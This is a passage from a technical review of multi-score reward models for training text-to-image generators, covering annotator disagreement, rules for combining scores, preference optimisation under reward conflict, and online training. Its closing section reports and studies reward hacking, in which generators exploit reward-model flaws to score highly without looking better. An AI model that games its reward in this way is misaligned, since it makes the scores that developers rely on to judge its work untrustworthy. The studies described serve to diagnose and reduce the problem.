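A more direct approach is to train on several people's ratings of each item. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for training on the observed distribution of answers instead of the majority answer, and models trained this way match human disagreement better. Its experiments use text, however, and collecting several ratings for every image would cost much more than Jin and colleagues' labels.

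*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025), also about text, describes two tests that would suit image ratings. One checks whether the model is less certain about items on which people disagree more. The other checks whether the model's probabilities match the proportions of people who gave each answer. Both are necessary, because a model that predicts 80% approval when only 20% of people approve has the right variance and would pass the first test. Jin and colleagues collected several ratings for each test image, but report only correlations and preference accuracy.

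Their test labels would be a poor basis for such a comparison anyway, because they leave out the highest and lowest rating of each image. This can change which pairs count in the accuracy figures. Suppose five people give image A ratings of 1, 4, 4, 4 and 5, and image B ratings of 3, 3, 3, 4 and 5. Both average 3.6, so the pair is a tie and would not count. Leaving out the extremes removes the 1 and raises A's average to 4, while B's falls to about 3.3, so the pair now counts, with A as the winner.

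People may often disagree strongly about artefacts. In *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), people rated images from 1 to 5 for realism and freedom from artefacts. For 62.2% of images, the gap between the highest and lowest ratings exceeded the study's threshold for extreme disagreement. Liang and colleagues' raters agreed more closely, perhaps because they had to mark the faults before scoring. Z-Reward's 89.6% agreement is with a trimmed consensus, and its agreement with any one person would probably be lower.

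### No matched test against a pooled score

None of these four projects compares its separate scores with a pooled score from the same base model trained on the same images. Jin and colleagues' baselines were all trained on the same ratings of separate dimensions. Their 89.6% accuracy cannot be compared with HPSv3's 76.9%, because the images, raters and questions were different. They also do not report accuracy for each dimension.

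Liang and colleagues and Guo and colleagues include PickScore, whose correlation with the overall ratings is only 0.20. This is the closest to a matched comparison, because PickScore was trained on the collection that supplied the RichHF-18K images. But it was trained on choices between images for the same prompt, not on the ratings, and its base model is older and weaker than ImageDoctor's. Wu and colleagues likewise did not train a single-output version of EditReward.

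RichHF-18K would make a fair test relatively easy because it has both overall ratings and ratings of three separate qualities. A researcher could train one model on the overall ratings alone and another on the separate ratings, then see which better predicts the overall ratings of new images. The second model would also need a rule for combining its three scores into one.

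## Turning several scores into one choice

A fixed weighted sum of several scores is a single score. If a developer always weights aesthetics at 40% and prompt faithfulness at 60% and looks only at the total, a model that learned to output that total directly would rank every image the same way. Separate scores help only if someone can change the weights or uses the individual scores, for example to reject images with bad anatomy however beautiful they are.

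### What a weighted sum cannot choose

Suppose a generator produces three images for one prompt, and a reward model rates each from 1 to 5.

| Image | Aesthetics | Prompt faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| B | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| C | 3.6 | 3.3 |

If aesthetics has a weight of a and faithfulness has a weight of 1 − a, the totals are:

A: 2.5 + 2a

B: 4.5 − 1.5a

C: 3.3 + 0.3a

A leads by 1.5 points on aesthetics and B leads by 2 points on faithfulness, so they tie when a point of aesthetics is worth 4/3 of a point of faithfulness. If aesthetics has weight a and faithfulness has weight 1 − a, A beats B when a exceeds 4/7, or about 0.57. The ratio of two weights is always an exchange rate, as *Ratings and rankings* (2011) explains for composite indicators, which merge several statistics into one index.

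No set of weights puts C first. Its weighted total cannot exceed 3.6, while the better of A and B always gets at least 3.64. Yet neither A nor B dominates C, which is more faithful than A and more attractive than B. If its aesthetics score stayed the same, C would need a faithfulness score above 3.7 to win under some set of weights. A person could reasonably choose C because it has no serious weakness, but no weighted sum of these two scores can reproduce that choice.

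Other rules can, as the table shows.

| Rule | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 3.50 | 3.75 | 3.45 | B |
| Weighted sum with 70% on aesthetics | 3.90 | 3.45 | 3.51 | A |
| Product | 11.25 | 13.50 | 11.88 | B |
| Lower of the two scores | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.3 | C |
| Aesthetics, if faithfulness is at least 3 | Rejected | 3.0 | 3.6 | C |

### Averages and minimums

*Unified Thinker* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the plain average of three scores as the reward. A language model plans the image and a generator draws it. A vision-language model then gives the image a score of 0, 1 or 2 for each of consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetic quality.

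This is easy to apply, but it reduces 27 possible score combinations to seven rewards. A beautiful, realistic image that ignores the prompt (0, 2, 2) gets the same reward as one that follows the prompt fully and is otherwise passable (2, 1, 1).

A rule that ranks images by their lowest score would put the second image ahead, by 1 to 0, but it ignores each image's other scores. An image with 5.0 for aesthetics and 3.2 for faithfulness would lose to C, although it is far more attractive and almost as faithful. The rule also requires the two scales to be comparable. If a stricter aesthetics scorer gave every image 1.2 points less, the rule would choose A instead of C. A weighted sum would still rank the images in the same order, because they would all lose the same amount.

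Wu and colleagues compared the minimum, the sum and the average as ways to combine EditReward's scores for instruction following and visual quality. The ImagenHub column gives a rank correlation with human scores, multiplied by 100, and the other columns give accuracy as a percentage.

| Rule | GenAI-Bench | AURORA-Bench | ImagenHub | EditReward-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 59.96 | 57.25 | 30.25 | 36.57 |
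| Sum | 59.63 | 55.19 | 32.93 | 37.60 |
| Average | 63.97 | 59.50 | 36.18 | 36.78 |

Wu and colleagues chose the average because it did best on three of the four tests. But the sum of two scores is twice their average, so the two rules always rank images identically. If they had applied both rules to the same trained model, the ImagenHub figures would have been equal.

The difference must come from training, because each rule was part of the loss for a separate model. Doubling the combined score changes its size relative to the model's uncertainty estimates. The model could compensate by giving smaller scores, but it may not learn to. Two training runs can also differ by chance.

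On GenAI-Bench, the average and the sum differ by 4.3 points, even though they rank edits identically when given the same scores. The average and the minimum differ by 4.0 points, so the experiment provides little evidence that averaging is a better way to choose between edits. The minimum may also do worse because, during training, each image's loss corrects only the lower of its two scores. A cleaner test would train one model on separate labels for the two qualities and then apply each rule to its scores.

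### Thresholds, caps and vetoes

A threshold prevents a high score on one dimension from making up for a very low score on another. Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Aware Reward Scaling*, use one to train a language model that rewrites prompts for a fixed image generator. They measure faithfulness as the CLIP similarity between the image and the original prompt. They measure aesthetics on a scale from 1 to 10 and compare the result with an image made from the original prompt:

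reward = exp(aesthetics − reference aesthetics) × similarity, if similarity > 0.2

reward = 0 otherwise

An image with a similarity of 0.19 gets no reward, however beautiful it is. Above the threshold, aesthetics affects the reward much more than similarity does. Raising the similarity from 0.2 to 0.3 multiplies the reward by 1.5, as does adding 0.41 points to the aesthetic score. Images generated from the original prompts had an average similarity of 0.27, so the threshold is fairly low and screens out clear failures.

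The threshold matters as much as the weights. In the example, applying a faithfulness threshold of 3 and then ranking by aesthetics selects C. A threshold of 2 would select A, and a threshold of 4 would select B. A threshold also makes small scoring errors important, because an image just below it is excluded while a nearly identical image just above it stays in the ranking.

In *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe a layered set of scores for training the image generator Qwen-Image-2.0. The base layer is prompt faithfulness, because they regard a stunning image that ignores the prompt as a failure. They add an aesthetics score for texture, lighting and composition, and then a portrait score for faces, skin, hair and anatomy.

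The faithfulness scorer has its own order of priority. It checks for the right objects in the right numbers, then for their attributes, then for their positions, and finally for actions and poses. An image that fails the most important checks can get only a low score, even if everything else is correct.

This cap applies only within the faithfulness score. Xu and colleagues then combine the layers in a weighted sum, so a high aesthetics score can still make up for a missing object. Suppose the cap is 2 and image A lacks something the prompt requested. A's faithfulness score falls from 2.5 to 2. A can still beat B, but only if the aesthetics weight is above 0.625, rather than 0.571 without the cap.

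For one set of comparisons, the same team gave human raters a stricter order: faithfulness to the prompt, then structural distortion, then texture, then aesthetic appeal. A lower criterion decides the result only if the images are tied on everything above it. This works for people, who can treat two good matches to the prompt as equal. A program that compares decimal scores would almost never find a tie, so faithfulness would decide nearly every pair. An ugly image with 1.0 for aesthetics and 4.6 for faithfulness would beat B. To avoid this, the program would need to treat scores within a set margin of each other as equal.

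Ban and colleagues use a veto for two faults that appeared when they trained a generator: garbled text that nobody requested, and photographic realism when the prompt asks for another style. If a detector finds either fault, any positive score from their pooled preference model becomes zero. For example, the total for an image with a preference score of 1.5 and a faithfulness score of 0.5 would drop from 2.0 to 0.5. A negative preference score is unchanged, and an image earns no bonus for avoiding the faults.

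Ban and colleagues compared this veto with a version that added points for avoiding the faults. Gemini 3.5 Flash judged images from each trained generator against images from the original one. With the Arena preference scorer, the generator trained with the veto won 63.5% of comparisons, and the one trained with added points won 52.6%. With PickScore, the figures were 57.1% and 41.9%. They argue that added points do worse because they give the generator another target to exploit.

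The veto did not raise the overall win rate, though. A generator trained without the detectors won 64.2% of comparisons with the Arena scorer and 58.1% with PickScore. The veto had a narrower benefit, since clean text accounted for 9% of the wins with it and 3% without it.

### Why a wider spread gets more influence

A dimension's influence on a weighted average depends on how much its scores vary, as well as on its weight. Suppose aesthetics and faithfulness each have a weight of 50%, but aesthetics scores have a standard deviation of 0.9 and faithfulness scores have one of 0.3. If the two are uncorrelated, aesthetics accounts for 90% of the variance in their average. An image that is one standard deviation better on aesthetics and two standard deviations worse on faithfulness gains 0.9 points and loses 0.6, so its average is higher.

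The problem is worse when the scores come from unrelated models. In Shekhawat and colleagues' results for 18 ways of producing images from the same prompts, average scores differ by up to 1.2 points on PickScore but by only 0.05 on CLIP similarity. If a developer added the two scores, PickScore would determine almost every ranking. *Multi-GRPO* (2025) identifies the same problem in training image generators, where rewards with larger values or wider spreads outweigh the others.

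The usual remedy is to standardise each score before adding:

standardised score = (score − mean) / standard deviation

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) proposed this order for training language models on several rewards. It worked better than adding the rewards first in their tests on tool use, mathematics and coding. Xu and colleagues and Ban and colleagues both adapted the method for images. Ban and colleagues separately tested their veto and several other parts of their method, but not standardisation, so their results do not show how much standardisation helped.

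Standardisation changes how much a point on one dimension counts relative to a point on another, and the size of the change depends on which images are in the group. With equal weights on the original scores, B beats A by 3.75 to 3.50. After standardising over A, B and C, A and B tie, because the faithfulness scores are more spread out and each point of faithfulness now counts for less.

Suppose a fourth image, D, scores 3.5 for aesthetics and 1.0 for faithfulness. A and C both dominate D, so nobody would choose it. But adding D's very low faithfulness score widens the spread on that dimension, which makes faithfulness less important and further reduces the value of B's advantage, so A wins clearly.

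Standardisation can also turn noise into a large difference. If four images score 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.91 for faithfulness, the last one is 2.3 standard deviations ahead of the others. Kan and colleagues met this problem when training RubricRM, whose rewards run from 0 to 1. They ignored any group of responses whose rewards had a standard deviation below 0.05. Without this filter, the average reward collapsed late in training.

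Calculating the standard deviation over a whole batch of prompts instead of for each prompt reduces the risk. Ban and colleagues do this, as does *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026). Xu and colleagues standardise within each prompt but first discard prompts whose images all get similar total rewards. This check could still keep a prompt whose images differ greatly in beauty but barely in faithfulness.

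### Counting the same quality twice

Suppose the developer adds a detail score that turns out to match the aesthetics score for all three images. With equal weights on the three dimensions, aesthetics now counts for two-thirds of the total. A beats B whenever that share is above 4/7, so A now beats B, although nobody decided to make aesthetics more important.

Real dimensions overlap only partly, but correlated scores can still influence a total more than their weights suggest. If two of three standardised scores have a correlation of 0.8 and the third is independent, the correlated pair accounts for 78% of the variance in an equally weighted total, despite having only 67% of the weight. Standardisation cannot correct this, because it adjusts the spread of each score without changing the correlations.

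The layers in Qwen-Image-2.0-RL probably overlap in this way for pictures of people. Unnatural skin texture can lower both the aesthetics and portrait scores, and a wrong number of fingers could affect the portrait score and the part of the aesthetics score that covers structural errors. Counting these faults twice may be reasonable for portraits, but a developer should know about it.

Lowering the weights of overlapping dimensions or merging them can help. A regression on human choices does some of this automatically, as VisionReward's small weights for related questions show. But *Ratings and rankings* found that correlations usually prevent the developers of an index from giving each component its intended importance, whatever non-negative weights they choose. For example, if detail and aesthetics have a correlation of 0.9, detail predicts 81% of the variation in a total that consists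 only of aesthetics, so by this statistical measure detail is still important with a weight of zero.

### Who sets the weights

In most of these systems, the designers choose the weights, often without asking what users want. Zhou and colleagues weight their three scores equally. Ban and colleagues also use equal weights and report that these worked consistently without tuning.

*Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* combines HPS v2.1, a pooled preference score, with CLIP's measure of prompt faithfulness. It weights them 1 to 1 for the generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 0.7 to 1.4 for the larger FLUX.1 Dev, which doubles the weight of faithfulness relative to preference. People are unlikely to value faithfulness differently for different generators, so the weights are probably settings that make training work rather than estimates of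 human priorities.

*PromptRL* (2026) avoids explicit weights by assigning one reward to each training prompt. Some prompts train the generator to place objects correctly, some to render text and some to score well on PickScore. The rewards therefore don't need a common scale, but the developer still has to decide how many prompts to assign to each one, which partly replaces choosing weights.

Even carefully chosen weights may fail to set priorities during training. Liu and colleagues found that when one goal was much easier than another, a language model often optimized for the easier goal even if the harder one had a larger weight. They therefore counted the easier reward only after the harder one reached a threshold, much as Shekhawat and colleagues count aesthetics only for images that are faithful enough.

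A single regression on people's choices produces one set of weights for every kind of picture. This is hard to justify, because a rule with fixed weights chooses the same image whatever the image is for. Someone who needs a diagram might give aesthetics a weight of 0.2, which selects B. For an expressive portrait, a weight of 0.7 selects A. A poster may have to be both attractive and correct, which could favour C and would require a different rule, not just different weights.

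Xu and colleagues sort prompts into categories such as portraits, landscapes and typography, and give each category its own weights for the scores. The portrait score counts more for portrait prompts, and faithfulness counts more for typography prompts. They argue that this stops one style from dominating, but they do not compare it with using a single set of weights.

Ban and colleagues tested a rule that depends on the prompt. One of their scores penalises additions that the user did not request, such as extra objects in a minimalist picture. Such additions may be welcome when the prompt asks for a country road in an Impressionist style. They had a language model label each prompt as strict, neutral or open, and applied the penalty only to strict prompts. This raised the trained generator's win rate from 60.5% to 64.2% with the Arena scorer and from 52.0% to 58.1% with PickScore.

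A second judge, GPT-5.4, found a large improvement with PickScore but almost none with the Arena scorer. Ban and colleagues also trained each version only once, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Still, the results favour adapting the rule to the prompt over applying the same penalty everywhere.

RubricRM writes new criteria and weights for each prompt, but the weights may matter less than the choice of criteria. Kan and colleagues sorted the criteria in its Gemini-written training examples into 12 groups. Each group's average weight fell between 24%, for lighting and realism, and 33%, for prompt alignment. The examples had 3.9 criteria on average, so an equal split would give each about 26%. Text rendering made up less than 2% of the criteria but had an average weight of 32% when it appeared. Gemini thus seems to have adapted the scoring for a poster mainly by including a criterion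 for text, although averages can hide larger differences between individual prompts.

Rules based on the prompt can also misjudge what the user wants. Two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts as strict or not, and their labels matched those of Ban and colleagues' classifier in 89.5% of cases. Even a perfect classifier could not distinguish between two people who type the same request for a diagram, one for a textbook and the other to decorate a wall. Only the users can say what they want, and some generators let them do so by accepting weights along with the prompt.

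## Training an image generator on several scores

Developers can train a generator on several scores in two main ways. They can score a fixed collection of images beforehand and train on pairs from it, or they can have the generator produce new images throughout training and use reward models to score each batch. Either way, they have to decide what to do when one image is better on one quality and worse on another.

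### Direct preference optimisation

Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains. To train one, developers add noise to existing pictures and have the model predict that noise. A smaller squared error in this prediction means the model has become better at producing pictures of that kind.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) applies this to pairs of images, with no reward model running during training. The developers keep a frozen copy of the original generator and add noise to both images in a pair. For each image x, they measure how much better the new generator predicts the noise than the frozen copy does:

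g(x) = frozen copy's error on x − new generator's error on x

loss = −log sigmoid(k × (g(winner) − g(loser)))

This is the Bradley–Terry loss again, with k × g(x) as the image's score. The constant k sets how much a small difference in error affects the loss. The two generators are identical at the start, so both values of g are 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose k is 10, and training lowers the error on the winner by 0.10 and raises the error on the loser by 0.05. The two values of g then differ by 0.15, and the loss falls to 0.20. The generator is now more likely to produce images like the winner and less likely to produce ones like the loser.

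### Reward conflict

Suppose the earlier prompt for two boats on a river produces a beautiful image with only one boat and a plain image with both. If people choose the beautiful one, DPO makes the generator more likely to produce beautiful rivers but also to leave out a boat. People chose the image for its beauty, despite the missing boat, but DPO receives one label for the whole image and cannot separate the two qualities.

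Reward conflicts, where one image in a pair is better on some scores and worse on others, are common. *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* compared human choices with four automatic scorers on Pick-a-Pic data, and only about 18% of the pairs had no conflict across all five labels. The aesthetics scorer had almost no correlation with the other labels: 0.01 with the human choices, −0.05 with PickScore, −0.07 with CLIP and 0.11 with HPS v2. The correlations among PickScore, CLIP and HPS v2 ranged from 0.42 to 0.47.

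A correlation near zero means that the more attractive image loses about half the time. Over many pairs, the pushes towards and away from beauty should roughly cancel out, so ordinary DPO would give the generator very little consistent guidance about beauty. This is a milder problem than teaching it to make ugly images.

The apparent harm that the paper reports is what DPO should produce. On pairs where the aesthetics scorer disagreed with the human choice, the generator's implied ranking (the image with the higher g) matched the scorer only 35% of the time after ordinary DPO. Because the scorer and the human preferred opposite images in these pairs, the generator had learned the human choice in about 65% of them.

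### Keeping only pairs without a conflict

The simplest remedy is to leave out conflicting pairs. Xu and colleagues did this by training only on pairs in which one image dominates the other across VisionReward's dimensions.

They had the generator SDXL make eight images for each of 63,165 prompts, which gave about 1.77 million possible pairs. About 760,000 passed the dominance test, and nearly every prompt had at least one usable pair. For comparison, they trained SDXL on a similar number of pairs ranked by HPS v2 and a similar number of human choices from Pick-a-Pic. The table shows average scores on prompts from DrawBench, a standard test set.

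| Source of training pairs | CLIP | Aesthetic Score | HPS v2 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original SDXL) | 0.273 | 5.463 | 0.282 | 22.25 |
| Human choices | 0.279 | 5.511 | 0.286 | 22.45 |
| HPS v2 | 0.277 | 5.599 | 0.292 | 22.58 |
| VisionReward, dominant pairs | 0.279 | 5.612 | 0.289 | 22.61 |

The generator trained on VisionReward's pairs led or tied on every measure except HPS v2, where the generator trained on HPS v2 had an obvious advantage. VisionReward's own subtotals also rose, from 0.755 to 0.894 for composition and from 0.550 to 0.670 for quality. Xu and colleagues do not report its subtotal for prompt faithfulness, the dimension most at risk from a conflict. Because the experiment changed the scorer and the selection rule together, it cannot show how much the dominance test contributed.

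A separate test of the rule used a video generator, CogVideoX-5B. One version trained on about 5,000 pairs chosen by VisionReward's total score, 28% of which contained a conflict, and the other on about 5,000 dominant pairs. VisionReward's score for prompt faithfulness fell from 1.733 to 1.697 after training on the pairs chosen by total score, but rose to 1.766 with the dominant pairs. The total score rose from 4.303 to 4.515 in the first version and to 4.573 in the second.

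This supports the idea that conflicting pairs can damage faithfulness, but VisionReward was used both to select the pairs and to score the results, so people might not see the same improvement. The rule also did not protect every quality. The movement score fell from 0.053 to 0.042, compared with 0.034 under ordinary training, even though no winner in the selected pairs had scored below its partner on movement. Many pairs may have tied on movement, in which case training on them would not have kept the score from falling.

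Xu and colleagues also tried a stricter rule that required dominance on every yes-or-no question instead of every broad dimension. The total was 4.514, no better than with ordinary pairs. To find enough pairs that passed, they had to accept smaller differences in total score, and the generator probably learns less from such pairs.

Lee, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models*, proposed a looser kind of selection called CaPO. It needs no new human labels. The original generator makes N images for each prompt, and several reward models score them. CaPO then replaces each raw score r with the image's average probability of beating the others:

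calibrated score of image i = average over the other images j of sigmoid(r_i − r_j)

Calibration puts every reward model's scores on a scale from 0 to 1. If one model gives three images scores of 2, 0 and 0, the calibrated scores are 0.88, 0.31 and 0.31. If another gives 10, 0 and 0, the calibrated scores are 1.00, 0.25 and 0.25. The second model's raw gap between the top image and the others is five times as large as the first's, but its calibrated gap is only about 1.3 times as large.

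CaPO ranks images by dominance, taking its winners from the images that no other image dominates and its losers from the bottom of the ranking. A winner can still score lower than its paired loser on one quality. Suppose four images have these scores for aesthetics and faithfulness: W (5, 3), X (4, 2), Y (3, 5) and Z (2, 4). W dominates X, and Y dominates Z. CaPO can pair Y as the winner with X as the loser, although X scores higher for aesthetics.

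The effect of such a pair depends on how far apart its average calibrated scores are. Like Z-Reward's teacher, the generator learns to match a gap of a particular size instead of widening it without limit, so a pair with nearly equal averages has little influence.

Lee and colleagues also trained SDXL on a single quality, using DPO with the aesthetics scorer VILA. The new images beat the original generator's 81.8% of the time on aesthetics but only 46.4% of the time on prompt faithfulness, as measured by VQAScore. Using CaPO's calibration and loss instead raised these win rates to 83.1% and 49.6%. This removed most of the harm to faithfulness while aesthetics was still the only reward, so some of the harm came from how DPO uses a score, not just from the choice of score.

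### Telling the generator which qualities each image won

Filtering out conflicting pairs discards most of the data when there are many labels. *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* introduces MCDPO, which keeps these pairs and gives the generator a win, loss or tie for each dimension as an extra input. In the boat example, the input for the beautiful image would be "win" for aesthetics and "loss" for faithfulness.

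Let γ be this list of outcomes for the winner, with 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. The reversed list, −γ, describes the loser. MCDPO defines an image's implied score under a list of outcomes as:

r(x | γ) = β log [p_new(x | prompt, γ) / p_original(x | prompt)]

The loss uses each pair in both directions:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(winner | γ) − r(loser | γ)) − log sigmoid(r(loser | −γ) − r(winner | −γ))

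Suppose a prompt asks for two boats on a river, and a training pair contains a beautiful image with one boat and a plain image with two. The generator learns to favour the beautiful image when the input is "aesthetics win, faithfulness lose", and the plain image when the labels are reversed. To produce a new image, the developer sets every dimension to "win". A generator trained only on conflicting pairs like this one has never received that input, so the method works only if the generator can learn the effect of each dimension separately and then combine them.

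The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on about 180,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic. Each pair had the original human choice and labels from four automatic scorers: an aesthetics predictor, CLIP, HPS v2 and PickScore. Every version of the generator had the same amount of training data. The table shows how often each trained generator's images scored higher than the original generator's. The average also includes results for HPS v2 and PickScore.

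| Training | Average | Aesthetics | CLIP | ImageReward | MPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 66.7 | 62.6 | 60.4 | 62.6 | 68.1 |
| DPO, only pairs without a conflict | 78.7 | 84.1 | 62.8 | 79.2 | 76.6 |
| MCDPO | 81.1 | 91.8 | 57.6 | 82.9 | 76.7 |
| Ordinary DPO, only conflicting pairs | 59.0 | 57.0 | 56.4 | 56.6 | 61.9 |
| MCDPO, only conflicting pairs | 77.0 | 83.2 | 56.0 | 74.0 | 74.3 |

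Filtering alone accounts for 12 points of the 14.4-point gap between ordinary DPO and MCDPO. Some of that improvement must come from extra information, because ordinary DPO used only the human choices, while the filter also used the four automatic scorers.

Those scorers also make up four of the six metrics in the average, which favours any method that trains on their labels. ImageReward and MPS supplied no labels, so they are a better test. MCDPO has a small advantage over filtering on these two metrics, 3.7 points on ImageReward and 0.1 on MPS. Filtering is 5.2 points better on CLIP.

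The extra input seems to help even without several labels. When the researchers gave the same design only the human choices, it averaged 73.5%, nearly 7 points above ordinary DPO. This is probably because MCDPO, unlike ordinary DPO, can steer away from the "lose" condition when it generates an image. Roughly half of MCDPO's lead over ordinary DPO may therefore not come from separating qualities.

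The results on conflicting pairs are the best evidence for MCDPO, since filtering out conflicts would leave nothing to train on. MCDPO leads by 18 points there, and it also leads on the independent metrics, by 17.4 points on ImageReward and 12.4 on MPS. However, ordinary DPO trained only on these pairs still improved on the original generator on all six metrics, so reward conflict seems to slow learning much more than it reverses it.

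Prompt faithfulness, as measured by CLIP, is MCDPO's weak point. Its CLIP win rate was slightly lower than ordinary DPO's on the Pick-a-Pic prompts and only 50.7% and 51.8% on two other sets of prompts, barely better than the original generator. The researchers found that aesthetics was easier to learn and tended to improve at the expense of CLIP. They reduced this problem by randomly changing some outcomes to "tie" during training. Without that step, the win rate was 96.0% for aesthetics and 49.2% for CLIP.

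In a small test on 100 prompts, people ranked images from five generators. MCDPO had an average rank of 2.14, compared with 2.90 for the next best method and 3.28 for ordinary DPO. The paper reports that MCDPO came first 46.5% of the time, but the five first-place shares add up to only 79%, so at least one is probably wrong. The test did not include the generator trained on filtered pairs, which would have been the most useful comparison.

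### Scoring new images during training

Unlike training on a fixed set of pairs, online training can correct faults that appear only after training has changed the generator, because the reward models keep scoring the generator's latest images.

Jin and colleagues used the small Z-Reward model to train an image generator. They calculated how each change to an image would affect its scores for prompt faithfulness, realism, aesthetics and physical plausibility, then worked backwards through the steps that produced the image to find out how to adjust the generator. All four scores rose over 10,000 rounds of training. Realism and aesthetics improved first, while faithfulness and plausibility rose more gradually.

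Professional annotators then compared the images with those from the generator before this training, without knowing which was which. On 400 prompts, the net preference for the new images was 41.3%, which is the share of prompts on which the new image was better minus the share on which it was worse. For example, being better on 60% of prompts, equal on 21.3% and worse on 18.7% would give this figure.

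That is a large improvement, and it was judged by people rather than another automatic scorer. But Jin and colleagues did not train a second generator on a pooled score, so it is unclear whether a single score from an equally accurate reward model would have worked as well. They also don't say how they combined the four scores.

The same gap affects the results for Qwen-Image-2.0-RL, which Xu and colleagues trained on the layered scores for faithfulness, aesthetics and portraits. On Qwen-Image-Bench, where an automatic judge scores images from 0 to 100, the overall score rose from 55.23 to 57.84. Aesthetics and faithfulness each rose by 1.6 points, and real-world fidelity rose by 4.3. The largest gain, 6.7 points, was in creative generation, which none of the three rewards measures directly.

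The model's Elo rating rose from 1115 to 1193 in a public arena where users vote between two anonymous images. A 78-point gap corresponds to winning about 61% of direct comparisons. These gains come from the whole process, including a final stage that merged the image generator with a separately trained image editor.

The technical report also compares two aesthetics reward models, one trained on ratings and the other on pairwise choices, by using each to train a generator. In the published examples, the model trained on ratings led to finer textures and fewer artefacts. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the extra information in ratings, but they support the comparison with only a few selected pictures, not measurements.

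### Reward hacking

A generator can learn to produce images that score highly without looking better to people. This is reward hacking, and it happens because every reward model makes mistakes that a generator can exploit.

Using several scores could make reward hacking harder, since a trick that fools one reward model may not fool another, but it could also give the generator more mistakes to exploit. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen-Image-2.0-RL with three rewards, and hacking still appeared rapidly when they trained on all 40 steps of image generation. The images got worse within a few iterations. They slowed the hacking by training on only some of the steps, mostly early ones that determine the overall layout.

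In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) studied the problem more systematically by training the generator Janus-Pro with different rewards, alone and combined. Training with HPS v2 led to bright, oversaturated pictures. Training with an object detector, which rewards images that contain the requested objects, led to simple scenes built around those objects.

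The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro. GPT-4o judged the images, and higher scores are better. The artefact scorer is an additional reward model that Hong and colleagues built.

| Rewards used in training | Prompt faithfulness | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS v2 | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| Object detector | 0.445 | 0.517 | 0.544 |
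| HPS v2 and object detector | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
| HPS v2 and artefact scorer | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |
| All three | 0.478 | 0.647 | 0.588 |

Training on HPS v2 alone made the pictures more attractive but less realistic and less faithful. Adding the object detector reversed both declines and raised aesthetics slightly further. This is good evidence that two different rewards can offset each other's weaknesses. Still, Hong and colleagues found oversaturated colours and malformed objects in images from the combined version too.

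They traced the remaining faults to the difficulty most reward models have in detecting artefacts. Combining scorers gives little protection against a fault that none of them can detect. On 202 pairs with one clean image and one containing artefacts, ImageReward did best among the existing models, scoring the clean image higher in 68% of cases. HPS v2 did so in only 53% and Aesthetic Score in 42%. The object detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs.

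Hong and colleagues therefore built a scorer for that fault alone. They asked a vision-language model whether an image contained unrealistic artefacts, used the probability of "no" as the score, and used an automatic procedure to improve the question's wording. The scorer gave the clean image a higher score in 80% of pairs. It is unclear whether the procedure used some of the same images, which would inflate the result.

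Adding the artefact scorer to HPS v2 raised realism from 0.475 to 0.661. A generator trained on four other rewards, including HPS v2 and the object detector, reached only 0.593, so what an added score measures seems to matter more than how many scores there are. However, aesthetics fell whenever Hong and colleagues added the artefact scorer to HPS v2, which they attribute to less exaggerated colours.

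An extra score can also become another target for the generator, as Ban and colleagues found when they gave points for avoiding faults instead of using a veto.

In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) more directly compared training on one reward with training on several. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo with CLIP, HPS and two more accurate reward models, ICT and HP. Training on CLIP alone for 400 steps raised the CLIP score by 7.3% and the ICT score by 6.2%, but lowered HPS by 2.8% and HP by 4.4%.

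Average scores can hide such problems, so Ba and colleagues also calculated the percentage of images that beat the original generator's on all four scores and the percentage that were worse on all four. The table shows both. PG-OT is their own method.

| Training | Better on all four | Worse on all four |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone | 8.1 | 9.1 |
| HP alone | 13.7 | 4.1 |
| Sum of four scores, equal weights | 12.7 | 3.2 |
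| Sum of four scores, best of four settings | 13.4 | 2.6 |
| PG-OT | 17.1 | 2.4 |

Compared with using HP alone, adding all four scores led to fewer images that were worse on everything, but no more that were better on everything. So a single accurate reward model was about as useful as a sum that included two weaker ones.

Ba and colleagues argue that much reward hacking comes from using the same target for every prompt. The usual loss is a constant target minus the weighted sum of the scores, but the highest score an image can realistically reach varies by prompt. Their explanation is not quite right for this loss, because changing the constant doesn't affect training. The problem is instead that the loss keeps falling as the weighted sum rises, even when the generator can raise the sum only by exploiting flaws in the scoring.

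PG-OT gives each prompt its own targets. The original generator makes 50 images for the prompt, and the method keeps as targets those that no other image dominates. During training, it matches new, worse-scoring images to these targets so that the total change in scores is as small as possible. An image that is already strong on one quality therefore tends to move towards a target that is also strong on it.

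Meanwhile, GPT-4o checks the images for early signs of reward hacking. If it finds any, the method drops the reward model responsible and returns to an earlier version of the generator. Once only ICT and HP remain, PG-OT also takes targets from the generator's newest images, so the generator can move beyond what the original version produced.

Ten annotators preferred PG-OT's images to the original generator's 76% of the time, to those from a generator trained on HP alone 61% of the time, and to those from one trained on a weighted sum of all four scores 80% of the time. The weighted sum therefore did no better against PG-OT than the original generator did. Ba and colleagues used 300 prompts, but all the published percentages correspond exactly to 93 comparisons, which would give each a margin of error of about 10 points.

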